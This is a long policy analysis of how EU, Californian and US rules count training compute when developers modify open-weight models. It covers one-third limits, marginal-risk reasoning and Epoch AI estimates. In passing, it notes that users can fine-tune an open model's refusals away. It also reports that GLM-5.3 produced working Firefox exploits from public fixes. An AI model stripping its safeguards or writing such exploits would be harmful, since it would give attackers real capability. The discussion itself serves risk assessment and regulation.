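The argument applies marginal-risk reasoning, which compares the risk after an event with the risk that would have existed anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the extent to which it increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. On this view, a test showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen is weak evidence about the effect of releasing it until someone has checked whether a search engine gives the same explanation.

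Their method, as listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk without open models, examines the existing defences, gathers evidence on what the release would add, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. In February 2024, they thought it was low in some cases, such as the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, where earlier technology had already provided evidence. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

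Kapoor and colleagues compare a newly released open model with what existed before it. The exclusion reasonably extends this comparison by using existing open models as the baseline for the next developer's work. But the original framework covers only intentional misuse, while compute thresholds also trigger duties concerning accidents and loss of control. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, lists a model's number of users and its access to tools among the possible sources of systemic risk. A company that connects an unmodified open model to millions of people's email accounts adds this kind of risk without adding capability or training compute.

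"Zero-effort" is also an exaggeration. Downloading a model takes almost no effort, but Kapoor and colleagues note that users may still lack the expertise or computing power to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier AI performance within a year. The floor is therefore lower for someone with a single gaming computer than for someone who can rent a server.

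In another respect, the floor is higher than it looks. An open model may refuse dangerous requests when published, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune the refusals away. If almost anyone can do this cheaply, the floor includes what the model can do without its refusals. The same goes for any other improvement that is cheap and widely understood. This supports the case for the exclusion, because a developer that makes such an improvement adds little that others could not have added.

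### The same reasoning in law

California's SB 53 includes a version of the floor argument in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), as quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

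Under that exception, a developer can disregard the risk from its model explaining a step in making a nerve agent if a textbook gives the same explanation, but not if the only other source is an open-weight model. California's legislature thus accepted marginal-risk reasoning but limited the baseline to sources such as websites and libraries, excluding open models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on the bill, lists the exception among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The analysis does not explain why AI models are left out of the baseline, but one effect is that one company's open release does not reduce the risks other companies must assess.

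The exception does not affect the compute total, because the definition matters only to developers already above 10^26 operations. It also covers only information, so a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack on its own cannot rely on the exception just because instructions for such attacks are online.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice uses open models as a baseline for security. Its signatories commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised release, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption covers only the security commitment, so the provider still has to assess the model's risks, put safety measures in place and report serious incidents.

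The Code also lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, and the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The provider then no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk. A model, downloadable or not, qualifies as a safe reference model only if its developer put it on the market before the Code's publication or took it through the full risk assessment, and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

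Both provisions compare finished models, regardless of what their developers started from. If two equally capable models are worse than the best downloadable one, both are exempt from the security commitment, even if one developer trained from scratch and the other fine-tuned an open model. An improved version that outperforms every downloadable model is not exempt, however little compute the improvement took. This applies the floor argument better than leaving compute out of a total does, because it measures capability directly, but it can only be done once a model is finished.

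### Proportionality

The best argument for the exclusion is that a full count can impose large duties on small contributions. Suppose someone downloads an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $70 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The fine-tuning uses 1/400,000 as much compute as the original training. But the total is above 10^25 FLOP, so under a full count this person would have all the duties that come with presumed systemic risk, even though the original model is free to download.

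Much of the required work would repeat what the original developer had already done, and some of it would be impossible. Under the Code of Practice, a provider's report should describe how the model was developed, including the training method and data, which someone who has only the weights may not know. One of the Code's recitals states that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. The Commission could also be burdened with nearly a thousand notifications about what is largely the same model if an open model above the threshold attracted as many fine-tuned versions as Qwen3 8B.

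This is a convincing case against a full count with no exceptions, but it rests on the small size of the addition and has little to do with openness. A company that spends $70 fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's own service makes an equally small addition, and making that company answer for the whole training run would be just as excessive.

Proportionality also does not justify ignoring large additions. A developer that adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training to an open model has paid about $6 million for computation alone and can afford to test the result. A rule that disregards small additions, through a secondary threshold or another minimum, would answer the proportionality argument while still counting upstream compute when the addition is larger.

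### Two developers with the same total

Suppose one developer trains a model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another downloads an open model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and trains it with a further 4 × 10^24, for the same total. If the two developers use equally good methods, and training in two stages works about as well as training in one, the models should be about equally capable. But if the open model's compute is excluded from the count, the first developer is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, while the second, with a count of 4 × 10^24, is well below it.

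The floor argument doesn't support this difference. Let g(C) be the capability that a total of C operations produces, and let F be the compute behind the best open model. The capability a developer adds to what is already available is then

added capability = g(C_up + C_own) − g(F)

where C_up is the upstream compute and C_own the developer's own. In the example F is 8 × 10^24, because the downloaded model is the floor. For the developer that trained from scratch, C_up is zero, and the added capability is g(1.2 × 10^25) − g(8 × 10^24). For the developer that built on the open model, it is exactly the same.

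So a regulator who cares about marginal risk has two consistent options. It can count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for both developers, or it can subtract the floor from both and count 4 × 10^24 for each. The exclusion subtracts the floor from only one of them. The resulting figure is also misleading, because a developer that used the same methods to train a model from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would get a weaker model than the open one. The exclusion assigns that same number to a model that is stronger than the open one, and therefore above the floor of what anyone could do before the second developer started work.

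Further training may often be less effective than training from scratch, because the second developer has to work with the base model's architecture and its original developer's choice of data. Defenders of the exclusion could raise this point, but it would justify only some discount on the upstream compute, and the exclusion reduces it to zero.

They could also cite the aim of sparing developers with small budgets. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the developer that trained from scratch spent about $8.4 million on computation and the other about $2.8 million. But this argument concerns who can bear the burden, and it would apply even if nobody else could use the base model.

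The floor argument does support raising the threshold for everyone. If a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP is free to download, a developer that trains an equivalent one from scratch adds little to what the public can do, and the case for regulating it is weaker than it was before the free one appeared. Casper and colleagues' principles include updating thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months. EU law allows for something similar. A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk can try to show, for instance with benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission expects the capability level that counts as most advanced to change over time. Both developers in the example could make this case on equal terms. However, the comparison is with the most advanced models, so a model could be better than every open one and still fall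 outside the systemic-risk category.

Another problem arises when several independent developers build on one another's work. Suppose that, starting from the 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, five developers in turn each add 4 × 10^24 FLOP and publish the result. The fifth model has taken 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but with the exclusion each developer counts only 4 × 10^24. At every step anyone can already use the previous version, but none of the five had a duty to assess the new capabilities before they became part of the floor. With a full count, the duties would begin with the first developer, at 1.2 × 10^25.

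### How much a small addition can change a model

Although the example so far assumes that a given amount of compute has the same effect whenever a developer spends it, some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that modest further development can substantially alter the capabilities of an already highly capable model. That is hard to reconcile with using the amount of added compute to measure added capability.

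For example, OpenAI's o1 was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch AI was not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model solved 10% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. After 8,000 steps, it solved 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

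These gains are largely in mathematics and science, where correct answers are relatively easy to check automatically and reward. They don't prove that the same training would improve a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Still, a developer could take an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and train it further with one-tenth as much compute. Under the exclusion, the developer would count only 4 × 10^24 FLOP and have no duties, even if the model had changed as much as GPT-4o did.

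One answer is that the floor includes improvements that take little compute, since others could make them too. That works for simple fine-tuning, but compute may be a small part of what makes a training stage difficult. Epoch AI notes that the success of reinforcement learning depends on the reward model, a separate model that scores outputs during training. When an OpenAI system achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's researchers credited a robust "universal verifier" and their reward models. A developer with such methods could use a modest amount of compute to take an open model well beyond what the public could do with it. Once the methods became public, other developers could repeat the result, and the floor would rise.

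**Reinforcement learning's share of compute.** According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and that reasoning training might soon make up most of the total. At those rates, reasoning training would catch up in about four to seven months if it started at a tenth of pre-training compute. It could not keep growing that fast for long afterwards, because it would then be limited by how quickly developers could expand their total compute.

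Epoch AI's data from May 2026 can't confirm the forecast because they don't divide training compute into stages, but they again show that compute and capability are only loosely related. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, open-weight models that the Chinese company Z.ai released three months apart, have the same estimated training compute, 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GLM-4.7 scores 144.6 and GLM-4.6 scores 141.4. DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated training compute is only 5% higher than that of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, but its ECI score is about four points higher. This is weaker evidence than the R1-Zero result because the uncertainty ranges overlap in both pairs and the comparison can't separate the effect of extra training from that of better methods.

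If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training compute, the exclusion will leave out a smaller share. A developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as others had used to pre-train its base model would be far above the threshold with a 4 × 10^25 base, but still below it with an 8 × 10^24 base. If the largest gains come early in reinforcement learning, as they seem to have done with the first reasoning models, a developer could get most of them before its own compute came near 10^25.

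### How high the floor is

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated three months and 7 points. The change is small and doesn't show that the gap is widening. In the May data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

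Some other comparisons show a larger gap. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning using photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis Epoch AI's estimate of four months could be closer to eight. The same analysis mentions that testing open models through a hosting company can overstate the gap, because the company may serve a degraded version.

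Whichever figure is right, the floor is now high enough to matter for safety. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model takes a series of actions by itself) that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. Anyone can read such a fix and try to work out which weakness it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

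Here the floor argument is partly right. A developer that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to write legal summaries has not given attackers this ability, and regulating that developer would not remove it. But a developer that trained the model to produce the same exploits for $10 each would greatly increase the danger, perhaps with very little compute. To tell the two developers apart, a regulator would have to compare each new model with the original. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes explicit triggers for such evaluations, which measure the change from one version to the next. One of its stated reasons is that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm could follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety protections.

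These models were trained with less compute than their capabilities might suggest. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading open-weight models and how much compute a developer could add before a full count reached 10^25.

| Open-weight model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Room below 10^25 under a full count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
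| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

All five are below the EU's 10^25 threshold. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the original GPT-4, which scored 126, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which scored 150. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 entry as speculative. If both estimates are about right, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute.

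With bases of this size, the choice between the exclusion and a full count matters less at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP than either side suggests. Suppose a developer gives Kimi K2.5 a reinforcement-learning stage as large, relative to the base, as R1-Zero's. That adds about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, costs about $800,000, and brings the total to 7.0 × 10^24. Both this developer, however much the model has improved, and the person who spends $70 on fine-tuning are below the threshold under either rule. The two rules give different results only for a developer that adds between 4.2 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 70% to 170% of what the base model took. The developer that added 4 × 10^24 to a base of 8 × 10^24 would be just under the threshold, even with a full count, if it had started from Kimi K2.5.

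Whether open resources count matters a great deal at the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Every model in the table used at least 40 times that much compute, so under a full count, anyone who fine-tuned one and published the result would become the provider of a general-purpose model. With the exclusion, a developer would first have to spend 10^23 FLOP of its own, which costs about $70,000. The proportionality argument is therefore most pressing at the threshold with the lightest duties. At California's 10^26 threshold, the two rules are nearly the same for these base models. A developer building on Kimi K2.5 would have to add 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold under a full count, and 10^26 with the exclusion.

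This could change quickly. Epoch AI's May data include no compute estimates for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are newer still. A model trained with 1.8 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 would be above 10^25 FLOP. If its developer published the weights, a full count would put everyone who fine-tuned it above the threshold too. Excluding open resources from the count would let a company use up to 10^25 FLOP to improve the model before any of the systemic-risk duties applied.

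## How existing rules treat further training of an open-weight model

None of the rules discussed here excludes upstream compute on the ground that the weights were free. Lawmakers who wanted to spare people who train an existing model further wrote a separate limit for the compute those people add. The EU sets this limit at a fraction of the original model's compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount, and a US export rule from January 2025 used the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage. California's SB 53 has no separate limit, and lawyers could read its wording as counting upstream compute in full or as coming close to excluding it.

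### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In spring 2025, the European Commission (2025) consulted on guidelines to cover this question. The version it approved, dated 18 July 2025, includes an indicative criterion that the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

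The European Commission uses the one-third figure as a proxy for a broader test of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes this idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. A modifier that stays below one third can't be certain that it has no duties, because the Commission still assesses each case individually.

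The Commission chose a fraction because the same change costs more compute on a larger model. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, training an existing model on d further tokens takes 6 × P × d operations, so

added compute ÷ original compute = (6 × P × d) ÷ (6 × P × D) = d ÷ D

The number of parameters cancels out. If the original developer trained a model of any size on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier becomes a provider when it trains the model on more than 5 trillion. Training on 5 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for one with 400 billion. The Commission's stated aim is equal treatment regardless of the number of parameters, so that nobody has a reason to avoid modifying smaller models.

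Under this fraction, however, the more data the original developer used, the more a modifier can add without taking on a provider's duties. If two models have the same number of parameters, but one was trained on 6 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion, a modifier could add 2 trillion tokens to the first and 12 trillion to the second before becoming a provider.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model is already in the systemic-risk category, the modifier has all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

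The rule applies only to outsiders, as the law firm Orrick emphasises in *EU Commission* (2025). Any later training by the original provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, belongs to the same model and adds to its total. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, it may be unclear which of them is modifying it. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model controls their copy of the weights, so it is usually clear that they are the modifier.

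A company can also become a provider without doing any training. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider.

**Unknown original compute.** The guidelines set default limits for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. The default is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is in the systemic-risk category, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. Each default is the lowest that a third of the original's compute could be for a model above the relevant threshold, so missing information nearly always makes the rule stricter. For GLM-4.7, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier could add about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1 million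 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Without an estimate, the limit would be 44 times lower, and reaching it would cost $23,000. The exception is a model that the Commission has placed in the systemic-risk category although it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because the default is then higher than a third of its actual compute.

**What counts toward the one-third threshold.** For a model outside the systemic-risk category, the guidelines define training compute as only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. For a model inside the category, training compute is cumulative and also includes, for example, generating synthetic data that is not public. The difference matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute can go into producing the outputs that are then rated. Someone modifying a model outside the category could argue that producing these outputs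 doesn't directly update the parameters, and so stay below the threshold. The guidelines don't address this argument.

Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The AI Office's published FAQ includes a section on models that another company modifies or fine-tunes, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

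### When a modification takes a model past 10^25

If a developer merges existing weights into its model or uses them as a starting point, the Commission counts the compute that went into those weights toward the 10^25 threshold. It makes no exception for weights that anyone can download.

This provision determines how much compute a model has taken, while the one-third rule determines whether the modifier is its provider. Together, they can leave nobody with a clear duty to notify the Commission about a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The company in the earlier example downloads a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.4 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.14 × 10^25. But it adds less than a third of the original compute, which would be 3 × 10^24, so it is not a provider under the indicative criterion. The original laboratory's model remains below the threshold because only training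 by the laboratory or on its behalf adds to that model's total.

With C_up for the original compute and C_own for the addition, the gap exists when

C_own ≤ C_up ÷ 3 and C_up + C_own > 10^25

Both conditions can hold only if the original model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it took more than 10^25, its provider already has the systemic-risk duties. The gap therefore covers only originals in the narrow range between these two values, and the modified model's total can be at most about 1.33 × 10^25. None of the five open-weight models in the previous table is in this range. Someone who trains Kimi K2.5 further becomes a provider after adding 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and reaches 10^25 only after adding 4.2 × 10^24. The developer that adds 4 × 10^24 to a model of 8 × 10^24 has also passed both limits.

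The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could close the gap without changing the text. It could treat crossing 10^25 FLOP as a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider. But this would give absurd results near the threshold. If the original model took 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a hobbyist who added 2 × 10^22 would have every systemic-risk duty, while someone who added half as much would have none. It seems better to accept the gap, because the modified model has used at most a third more compute than a model just below the threshold.

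The problem is larger when the original model is very large. If the original took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier becomes a provider only above 4 × 10^25. A company that adds 2 × 10^25, at a cost of about $14 million, has used twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold but has no duties under the indicative criterion. If it had used the same compute to train a model from scratch, it would have all of them, even though that model would probably be much weaker than the modified one.

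The EU's rule is therefore sometimes more lenient than the open-resource exclusion. Under the exclusion, the company that added 2 × 10^25 would be above the threshold, because the exclusion ignores only other people's compute. In general, for systemic-risk duties, the EU's rule is more lenient than the exclusion if the original model took more than 3 × 10^25, because a third of the original compute is then more than 10^25, and stricter if it took less.

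For the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider, the exclusion is stricter on modifiers than the one-third rule when the original model took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and every leading open-weight model took far more. A company that adds 10^24 FLOP to Kimi K2.5 is not a provider under the one-third rule. If the exclusion replaced that rule, the company would be a provider, because its own compute is ten times the 10^23 threshold. Supporters of open models who want the EU to adopt the exclusion should therefore want it alongside the one-third rule, since replacing the rule would give many modifiers new duties.

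### SB 1047's fixed limit

SB 1047 would have covered a new model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds would have applied until 2027, when a state agency was to take over setting them.

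The cost condition would have become more important over time. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so at first a modifier that reached the compute limit would also have met the cost condition. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same training would cost less than $10 million after a little over two years. From then on, a modifier would have needed more than 3 × 10^25 operations to become the developer of a covered model. As prices fall, a limit in dollars continues to protect developers with small budgets, but it also lets them build steadily more capable models without any duties.

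Below the limit, the modified model counted as a derivative of the original. The modifier was exempt, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill had no separate test for modifying models that were not covered to begin with.

### The AI Diffusion rule's 25%

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, was a US export regulation. Among other things, it required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries. This requirement covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting pre-training and all later training. The Bureau left out models whose weights the developer had published, because it judged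 that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being and knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations.

The rule also covered companies that download an open model, train it further and keep the result closed. To leave room for ordinary fine-tuning, the Bureau exempted these models unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text, which is the part with legal force, gives 2.5 × 10^25.

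Law firms have given different accounts of what the 25% is a share of. The regulation refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", and the entry for model weights has two notes with that number. One is a technical note that defines operations as those used for pre-training and any subsequent training. The other exempts closed models that are weaker than the best open one. A reference to a definition fits only the technical note, so the 25% is most naturally a share of the total, including the addition itself:

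C_own > 0.25 × (C_up + C_own), which is the same as C_own > C_up ÷ 3

This equals one third of the original model's training compute, the same fraction that the European Commission adopted six months later. For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 4 × 10^25. A quarter of the original compute alone, excluding the further training, would be 3 × 10^25.

The competing interpretation may come from another part of the regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces. Under that part, approved data-centre operators could not train the controlled models in most countries, but could fine-tune them there if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the operations "of the original AI model". That wording clearly measures the added operations against those of the original model, but it applied to the operators' approval, not to the exemption for models built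 on open weights.

The Bureau counted upstream compute in full but exempted small additions. The limit on an exempt addition was the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage, so the fixed amount applied when the original model had used up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the percentage applied to larger originals. Suppose a company had downloaded a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and added 6 × 10^25. Its total of 1.1 × 10^26 would have exceeded the main threshold and its addition would have exceeded both limits, so it would have needed a licence to export the closed weights. Under the open-resource exclusion, it would have counted only the 6 × 10^25 operations it added and needed no licence.

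The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one rests on a version of the capability-floor argument. It applied to any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced open model on a range of benchmarks. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model's weights if a better model were available to everyone. As open models improved, the exemption could have raised the effective threshold for every developer, including those that trained from scratch. The exclusion, by contrast, subtracts the floor only for developers that build on open models.

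Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and AGORA now lists it as defunct. There is therefore no record of how the 25% limit would have worked in practice.

### SB 53 and the preceding foundation model

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines by the models they train. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation ...". The statute doesn't specify whether the original training run must be the developer's own.

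On one reading, a foundation model that someone else trained and published counts as a "preceding" model, since the text includes "the original training run" without specifying who performed it. The modified model's total is then the upstream compute plus the compute for the modification, however small. If an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a person who spent $70 on fine-tuning it would have made a frontier model. To avoid that result, they could only argue that such a small change isn't "material".

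The other reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power to meet the specification for one. The person who spent $70 has not used 10^26 operations, so they are not a frontier developer and have none of the duties, even if the modified model is a frontier model. On this reading, SB 53 comes close to the open-resource exclusion, although it would leave out other people's compute whether or not they had published the weights.

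The second reading seems better. If the upstream compute always counted, the words about what the person has used would add nothing to the definition, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would already meet the condition. The second reading also avoids making hobbyists publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. However, the specification the person has to meet includes the original training run, so a regulator could argue that the cross-reference to it makes the upstream compute count. Legislators could settle this by adding "by the developer" after "original training run".

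Much the same question arises under New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, which state legislators amended to bring it closer to California's. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. One company trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26, and another uses 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.65 × 10^26. Both keep their modified models closed.

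| Rule | Limit on added compute (FLOP) | Company that adds 2 × 10^25 | Company that adds 4.5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, with a cost above $10 million | No new covered model | New covered model |
| AI Diffusion rule (defunct) | 4 × 10^25 | No export control on the weights | Export control on the weights |
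| SB 53, if others' compute counts | None | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| SB 53, if only own compute counts | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| Open-resource exclusion, EU threshold | 10^25 | Above | Above |
| Open-resource exclusion, California threshold | 10^26 | Below | Below |

The SB 1047 row applies only if the original model cost more than $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, it would have cost about $84 million, so the bill's test for modified models would not have applied.

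The three rules with a separate limit for modifiers give the same result for both companies. Their results would differ only for a company that added between 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which, of the three, only SB 1047 would have covered. The interpretation of the AI Diffusion rule's 25% matters in the same range. The two readings of SB 53 differ much more, and its row in the table depends more than any other on the meaning of a few words.

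Cursor, which makes a code editor, reportedly built its coding model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, and the base model reportedly accounts for about a quarter of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so Cursor's own training would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. Cursor's training would therefore have used about three times the compute of the original model, well above the EU's limit of one third. If Composer 2 is versatile enough to count as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would be its provider and have systemic-risk duties.

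The exclusion would make no difference here, since Cursor's own compute is above 10^25. It would matter only if the base model accounted for between about 37% and 58% of the total compute. If its share were above that range, the whole model would be below the threshold, and if it were below that range, Cursor's own training would exceed the threshold. Composer 2 is well below California's 10^26 threshold on either reading of SB 53.

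These figures are rough because the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and the reported share are both uncertain. Still, the case suggests that large modifications have arrived sooner than the Commission may have expected. In July 2025, the Commission described the one-third rule as primarily forward-looking and thought few modifications would meet it at the time.

### Fixed and relative limits

The main objection to both kinds of limit is that a modification can be powerful without using much compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind both R1-Zero and o1 would fall below the EU's one-third limit. An outside company that made an equally large improvement to an open model would probably not become a provider, even though regulators and customers would want to see its documentation and test results.

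The Commission can reply that its real test is whthe change is significant, and that it may revise the figure as technology develops. But a numerical limit is useful because a developer can check it before training starts, and it stops being useful in this way if the Commission can disregard it afterwards. A lower limit would still let developers check in advance. However, a limit of a twentieth of the original training compute, for example, would also cover a company that trained a model on 800 billion tokens of legal documents when the original developer had used 15 trillion tokens of general text. That company may have changed little except the model's knowledge of law.

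Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training, which would make a limit for modifiers unnecessary. Their objection to re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning is convincing for small changes, but less convincing for cases like Composer 2, where the later training may have used three times as much compute as everything before it.

Relative limits also let companies use more compute to modify a model when the original is larger. The Commission defends this on the grounds that training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. That reasoning works if the aim is to identify models that differ from the original, which is the right aim for documentation, because customers need new information only when the model has changed. But systemic-risk duties concern what the finished model can do, so it is hard to justify setting the highest limits for companies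 that modify the most capable models.

One solution would be to keep the one-third rule but cap it at the main threshold, so that a modifier has systemic-risk duties if

C_own > C_up ÷ 3 or C_own > 10^25

when the original is already in the systemic-risk category. The company that added 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then have the same duties as one that used 2 × 10^25 to train from scratch. Hobbyists and small firms would not be affected, since 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. The AI Diffusion rule did the opposite by using whichever limit was higher, which suited its aim of leaving most work on open models alone.

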